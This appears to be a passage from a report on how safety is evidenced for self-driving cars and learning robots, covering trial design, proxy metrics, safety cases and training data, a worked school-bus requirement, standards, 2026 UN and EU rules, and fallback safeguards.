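The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) compared robot policies pretrained on many tasks with policies trained from scratch on one task, using about 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The trials ran in random order, and the people running them didn't know which policy controlled the robot, because otherwise someone hoping for a certain result might put a mug in an easier place or count a clumsy attempt as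 a success. The pretrained policies learned new tasks from considerably less data and coped better with changed conditions. The institute also warned that many robot-learning papers run so few trials that they may be measuring noise.

*RoboArena* (2025) addresses the lack of variety in such tests. Researchers at seven universities chose their own tasks and settings, ran two policies on each without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. More than 600 comparisons produced a ranking of seven policies, which the developers found more accurate than a ranking from a conventional test in one place. But a ranking doesn't measure how often the best policy fails, and that policy could win nearly every comparison while still dropping one glass in ten.

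Testing a language model takes far less time and money than testing a robot. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions and each answer uses 1,000 tokens. At $5 per million tokens, the test costs $50, and running it on many computers at once takes under an hour. By comparison, 10,000 five-minute robot trials take 833 hours. If an hour costs about as much as teleoperation in Chinese data centres ($75 to $105), the test costs $62,000 to $87,000. The robot's owner also has to pay for new trials after every update, and people can never reset the table exactly as it was, whereas a language-model developer can give every new version exactly the same questions.

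### Measuring something more common than harm

Because deaths are too rare to measure quickly, developers can instead measure more frequent events, such as near misses, hard braking or minor crashes. If near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes, as in the Michigan researchers' simulations, a fleet can measure their rate in a thousandth of the distance it would need for crashes. Kalra and Paddock recommend adding simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and accelerated testing to road tests.

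Researchers can also learn more from each crash by measuring its severity. Waymo's cars record how much a collision changes a vehicle's speed, which is one of the best predictors of injury. The change was under 1 mph in 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but people caused all the original crashes, so the test couldn't reveal crashes that only a machine would cause.

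All these substitutes depend on a conversion rate. For near misses, it is

$$\text{deaths per mile}=\text{near misses per mile}\times P(\text{death}\mid\text{near miss})$$

and the last term may differ between people and machines. A car that brakes late but very precisely could have many near misses and few crashes. Another could keep a generous distance from everything it detects, and so have almost no near misses, while occasionally failing to detect a pedestrian at all.

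Estimating serious crashes from the number of injury crashes can be far off, as Waymo's data show. In its human benchmark, about 6% of injury crashes cause serious injury or death. At that rate, Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. The estimate overstated the danger here, but it could understate it for another design or on faster roads.

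This kind of error has killed patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because those heartbeats were a known warning sign of sudden death. A large trial then found that two of the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

A developer can test whether near misses are a good substitute for injuries in measuring safety by checking whether cities, software releases or fleets with more near misses later have more injuries. Waymo now has enough injury crashes to attempt this. Doing the same check with deaths will take far longer, and developers of household robots don't yet have the injury records to begin.

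## How training and test data enter the safety argument

No count of miles, trials or near misses can show by itself that a new release is safe, so developers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

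### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe to carry passengers in Austin without a driver". That claim is too broad to test directly, so engineers split it into narrower ones, usually hazard by hazard, until they reach claims that evidence can support, such as "the car stays behind a stopped school bus until its red lights turn off". In the argument, they explain why the narrow claims together establish the broad one. The evidence might include results from thousands of recorded encounters with stopped school buses, tests on a track, and the fleet's record from last month.

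Test data supports a safety claim more directly than training data does. Even a million perfect recordings of school buses show only that a network could have learned to wait for them. Hawkins and colleagues accept that good data can't guarantee a safe model, and they use the argument about training data as a reason for confidence in the main argument rather than as part of it. Training data still matters because no test covers everything. If a network trained on no snowy scenes does well on 50 of them in testing, the score may be luck.

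Hawkins and colleagues warn that machine-learning developers often leave their requirements implicit in the data. This works for keeping to a lane, because nearly every recording demonstrates it. Recordings of a rare event may be few, and some of the drivers in them may have done the wrong thing, so someone has to write down the right behaviour before anyone can check the data against it.

### Relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness

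Data is relevant if it matches the conditions in which the machine will work. For example, Hawkins and colleagues rule out aerial pictures of roads for a network that uses images from a car's own cameras.

Accuracy means that the labels and measurements match the facts. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for reading retinal scans whose errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote.

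A balanced dataset has suitable proportions of the categories and conditions that affect safety. One model for predicting kidney failure was trained on records that were 93.6% male, although doctors would use it for women too. The proportions do not have to be equal or match ordinary traffic, as long as developers correct for any event they over-represent.

Completeness means the data covers the full range of conditions the machine will work in. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, and a program can check whether the dataset has an example of each. Adding three levels of dirt on the lens and four kinds of damage to the sign raises the number to 202,272. Hawkins and colleagues say completeness is out of reach for most practical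 systems, so the developer has to identify the gaps and explain why they are acceptable.

Even a dataset with every combination from the engineers' list could miss something, because a street is an open world, meaning that nobody can list everything that might appear in it. The list might leave out a school bus on the back of a tow truck, or a new model of bus that goes on sale next year. Engineers can find out that the list is incomplete when a recording shows something that isn't on it, but they can't prove that it is complete, however many recordings they collect.

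### One requirement from hazard to road

The stopped school bus example below shows how a developer can connect a hazard to particular recordings. It does not describe any company's practice, and most of its numbers are assumptions.

The hazard is that the car passes a stopped bus and hits a child who is crossing. The operational design domain is Austin's streets with limits up to 35 mph, by day and night, in rain but not snow. The car must stop short of the bus and stay there until the red lights are off and the stop arm has folded in. The distance it needs is

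$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}+g$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ its reaction time, $a$ its braking and $g$ the gap it leaves. At 35 mph (15.6 metres a second), with half a second to react, gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared and a gap of 6 metres, this comes to about 55 metres. A single picture can't distinguish a flashing lamp from a steady one, so the network also needs about a second of video, during which the car travels another 16 metres. It therefore has to start watching the lights from about 70 metres away.

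This determines what the recordings must contain. The developer might specify video clips from at least that distance in five kinds of light, from four angles, with four levels of obstruction, for three bus designs and three signal states (amber, red and off). That makes 720 combinations, or 14,400 clips if each combination needs 20. Clips with the signals off are necessary because a network trained only on active signals might stop for every parked bus.

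School bus laws vary by region, as do the buses themselves. Most American states let oncoming drivers continue past a stopped school bus on the far side of a divided road, so the label "must stop" could be right for a clip in one state and wrong in another. It is safer to label what the bus's lights are doing and store each state's rule separately.

Besides recordings of lights, the developer needs recordings of buses that stay stopped for several minutes, and tests of what the car does while it waits. The fault behind Waymo's recall appeared after the cars had begun to yield.

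A fleet will record the common combinations in ordinary driving. The developer can stage the rarer ones with a hired bus on a test track, and log why the staged recordings are a fair substitute for real ones. Two people label each clip independently, and a third settles any disagreement. If an audit of 300 random clips finds no mistakes, the label error rate is probably below 1%. That may be good enough for training but not for testing. If 1% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect network would seem to miss 100 buses in 10,000, when the developer wants to show that it misses only one.

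A separate team should collect the test clips and keep them from the developers. A network can memorise any example, so developers who see a clip it failed on might train it to handle that clip without fixing the underlying weakness. Hawkins and colleagues want the separate team to look for realistic ways to make the network fail. The team also has to put all the clips of the same bus stop in either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and would otherwise end up in both.

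For the acceptance threshold, suppose the fleet meets 3,000 stopped buses a week, or 156,000 a year. A child is in the car's path at one in 50 of them, and a car that has missed the signals still brakes for the child 99 times out of 100. If the car misses a fraction $m$ of the buses, the expected number of collisions a year is

$$156{,}000\times m\times\frac{1}{50}\times\frac{1}{100}\approx 31m$$

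For the fleet to have fewer than one collision in ten years, $m$ has to be below about one in 310. The calculation is uncomfortable, but any threshold implies some number of collisions. It also assumes that the car's two mistakes are independent, and this may fail because low sun that hides the lights may also hide the child. At one miss in 310, the fleet would still pass about 500 buses illegally each year, so the law requires a lower miss rate than the collision estimate does. At one miss in 10,000, there would be about 16 illegal passes a year. Showing that the rate is no higher than that takes some 30,000 encounters without a miss, which is more than the clip collection contains but only ten weeks of the fleet's driving.

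After release, the car's software can flag movement past an extended stop arm, but only if it detects the arm, so the company should compare these reports with recordings from cameras on the buses. If the cars miss one stop arm in 10,000, three violations in the same week would happen by chance about once in five years. The company could decide in advance to suspend driving at school times after three violations in a week.

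Engineers will want to train the network on any violations they find. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, safety systems in regulated vehicles don't learn on the road. A retrained network counts as a new version, which the manufacturer has to validate again. Once a violation is in the training data, it is no longer a fair test, so the test team also has to find new examples.

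### What the standards require

Two ISO standards for road vehicles cover different causes of harm, and both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO 26262, which predates most driving systems that use machine learning, covers harm from faults such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, because the system's abilities were too limited or someone misused it in a foreseeable way. Its central idea is to divide scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers test the known hazards directly and use broad driving data to find unknown ones.

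ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both approaches to artificial intelligence in road vehicles and treats a dataset as an engineered product with a life cycle. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes such a cycle, from dataset requirements and design through safety analysis and validation to maintenance. Every safety requirement has a two-way link to the requirements for its data. If 200 clips turn out to have the wrong label for the stop arm, an engineer can follow the links to find which safety claims have lost support.

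UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists the topics a safety case must cover, including training data, but lets the developer choose methods and thresholds. It also calls for independent assessment and for indicators that show when an assumption has failed during use, such as three bus violations in a week.

AMLAS, a free method from the University of York, divides the safety argument for a learned component into six stages, from defining the argument's scope to deployment, and supplies a template argument for each. It focuses on networks trained on labelled examples before release, especially classifiers, so it suits a network that recognises bus signals better than a policy that outputs steering commands. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 difficult to apply consistently to complex systems that learn from data.

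Robot standards have no equivalent dataset requirements. ISO 10218 for industrial robots, revised in 2025, and ISO 13482 for personal care robots concentrate on the machine's force, speed and stopping, and on the safeguards that keep people away from it. This suited robots whose every movement an engineer had programmed. But developers of household robots that learn from data have no agreed way to decide whether recordings from 100 kitchens are enough.

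### The law in December 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations on fully automated driving, with the same requirements under two treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a car approved in one member of the 1958 agreement can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada adopted the rules under a 1998 agreement instead. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules under the 1998 agreement are non-binding templates, and each country must decide whether to put them into its own law.

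The binding version, UN Regulation 185, isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's 62 members (at least 13) object by 30 January 2027.

Under these rules, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence must combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data, and the manufacturer must monitor its cars after release and report safety-related incidents (Gardner, 2026, *UN Automated Driving Regulation*). The rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and this monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. This lets manufacturers fit the evidence to their system, but the reliability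 of an approval then depends on the assessor's ability to find gaps in the manufacturer's data.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". These properties are close to those in AMLAS, and the qualification allows for the fact that nobody can prove completeness. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Act treats many driving components as high-risk. But Article 10 doesn't apply to them directly, because Article 2 leaves cars and other products listed in Section B of the Act's first annex to their own safety laws. The European Commission only has to take Article 10 into account when it writes new requirements for automated vehicles.

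The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation, came into force on 27 July 2026 (ERTICO, *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*). It delayed the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), with the later date for AI built into regulated products. The provisional text of May 2026 also moved machinery, which includes most robots, to Section B, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. If the final law kept that move, Article 10 applies to robots only indirectly, as it does to cars.

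The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess machinery in which a self-evolving, machine-learned component performs a safety function. The wording does not make clear whether this includes a network that stops learning before sale. The requirement also may not apply to a robot whose learned policy chooses the movements while a conventional controller enforces the safety limits, because the policy then performs no safety function.

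The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving systems. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes, and a June 2025 amendment gives them five days to report the most serious ones. NHTSA wouldn't have learned of Waymo's school-bus fault from these reports, because the cars hit nobody. In July 2026, the agency asked for comments on new guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases. GlobalAutoRegs lists the comment period as ending in July 2027.

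### What companies publish

Waymo published its safety case framework in 2023. Its top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, and it considers hazards from the vehicle's hardware, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, published a framework in 2021 that divides acceptable safety into five claims: that the vehicle is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Aurora completed the safety case for its route between Dallas and Houston before starting driverless trips there in 2025.

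Both companies have published the structure of their safety arguments and some of the evidence, but outsiders can't trace a requirement to the underlying recordings and check them. Waymo's crash records are the main data outsiders can examine, but they describe driving results rather than the training set.

Makers of general-purpose robots mostly publish hours of training data and success rates, such as Generalist's 99% for folding boxes. Google DeepMind has also published a safety test, ASIMOV, with questions based partly on hospital injury reports. It measures whether a model can recognise dangerous actions, but a model could answer every question correctly and still control a robot arm badly. No maker of a general-purpose household robot appears to have published a full safety case.

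Language-model developers publish system cards, which report test results for a new model, including its dangerous abilities and how often it refuses harmful requests.

| | Driving safety case | Robot announcement | Language model's system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | acceptable risk on stated roads | success at stated tasks | usually several separate findings |
| Conditions of use | specified in detail | often a few rooms or tasks | nearly any conversation |
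| Training data | data process, little of the data | hours and sources | general description |
| Evidence after release | crash rates, for Waymo | rarely any | varies, often reports of misuse |

Language model developers often report failures more openly in system cards than robot companies do in their announcements. But a language model has no operational design domain comparable to the city where a self-driving car operates, so its developer can't say which conditions the test data should cover.

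### Whether anyone can argue for a single network

The school-bus chain depends on one part of the car recognising the signals and another deciding what to do. Engineers can then give each part its own requirement. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a component has to identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. An end-to-end model, a single network that turns sensor data into a planned path, may have no output for "the red lights are flashing". In that case, engineers have no such output to compare with a label, and when the car drives past a stopped school bus, they can't easily find out whether it missed the lights or misjudged how long to wait.

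Critics conclude that nobody can make a convincing safety argument for an end-to-end network part by part. They also worry about updates, because retraining such a network can change any of its behaviour, so much of the old evidence no longer applies. If engineers retrain only a separate signal detector, they can repeat its tests and check its connections to the rest of the car.

Companies such as Wayve and Tesla, which favour single networks, can reply that the safety of passengers and pedestrians depends on how the whole car behaves. Parts that each pass their own tests can still fail when combined, as happened when Waymo's new predictions interacted with an older feature. Splitting the system into parts can also discard information. If a detector outputs only "pedestrian, 20 metres", the planner receives no information that the pedestrian is looking at her phone.

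Testing the whole system answers the first objection for common events. For rare ones it takes too many miles, so developers add an independent check on the network's output. A simple program can reject any path that leaves too little room to brake. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous path with probability $p$, the checker misses a fraction $c$ of the dangerous paths it could catch, and a fraction $s$ come from a cause that also defeats the checker. The chance that a dangerous path gets through is

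$$p\,\big[s+(1-s)\,c\big]$$

With $p$ at one in 1,000 and $c$ at one in 100, the chance that both fail is one in 100,000 if the two never fail for the same reason. If the cause of 10% of the dangerous paths also makes the checker fail, the chance rises to about one in 9,000. The checker therefore helps most when it uses different sensors and different methods. Lidar can measure the distance to an obstacle without learning, but no simple measurement is enough to tell that a school bus's stop arm means "wait". To catch an illegal pass, the checker needs its own learned detector, with separate training and test data.

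Staged release limits the damage from faults that tests miss. If a company first installs an update on 5% of its fleet, those cars might meet 150 stopped buses a week. A fault that causes one illegal pass in 100 encounters would probably show up within two weeks, after about three violations instead of the 60 the whole fleet would have committed. But if the fault causes one in 2,000, roughly the rate of recorded violations by Waymo's cars, the first violation would take about 13 weeks on average to appear, which is longer than most companies would wait before releasing each update to the whole fleet.

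The critics' objection is more convincing when it says that end-to-end models make it harder to diagnose faults and reuse old evidence than when it says that nobody can make a safety case for such a model. Developers can also compromise. Waymo trains its driving model as a whole but has it produce readable outputs, such as the objects around the car, and checks the paths it proposes. Engineers can label and test those outputs, although a correct description of the scene doesn't prove that the model used it to choose the path.

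### Safeguards that need little data

Some protection doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. For industrial robots that work beside people, the international limits allow a steady force of 140 newtons on a hand and twice that in a brief impact. The highest safe speed follows from mechanics:

$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{m\,k}}$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the force limit, $k$ is the stiffness of the hand and $m$ combines the masses of the hand and the robot's moving parts. For an arm with 10 kilograms of moving parts, $m$ is about 0.57 kilograms. With a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, the limit is about 1.4 metres a second. A separate controller can enforce it however badly the policy behaves, so the safety case needs far less evidence about the training data.

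The calculation assumes the robot is blunt. A kitchen knife can cut deeply with a small fraction of the permitted force, so a robot holding one also has to recognise a toddler's hand on the chopping board.

Stopping works well in a car park. The EU limits registrations of each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 a year, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that cap for cars that park themselves. These cars may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision in their direction of travel. The maker has to state the smallest person its system can detect, and testers place an object of that size in spots such as behind a curve, at the top of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The car must also stop if it detects damage to itself or misuse, reaching a stable, stationary state that regulators call a minimal-risk condition.

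A proposed amendment to the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), includes a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops in about two seconds and 9 metres. From 108 km/h, it takes 7.5 seconds and 113 metres, and the car is then stationary in a lane where a driver behind can cover 90 metres while looking at her phone for three seconds. Stopping can do harm even at low speed, as when Waymo's cars froze during the San Francisco power failure and blocked other traffic.

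A robot carrying a pan of hot oil has a similar problem. If an emergency stop cuts its power, a gripper that needs power to hold on will drop the pan, and a humanoid may fall over. If the robot freezes with its motors on, it keeps holding the pan up, perhaps above the child whose approach triggered the stop. The safest action is to put the pan down on a clear, heatproof surface, just as the car should reach the hard shoulder.

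Both actions require the machine to perceive its surroundings and move skilfully after something has gone wrong. If a camera has died, the robot or car has to find the worktop or the road shoulder without it. Ordinary demonstrations come from machines whose cameras all work, so developers have to create training examples by blanking out a camera in existing recordings or staging the failure. They then have to test the fallback as thoroughly as the task it interrupts.
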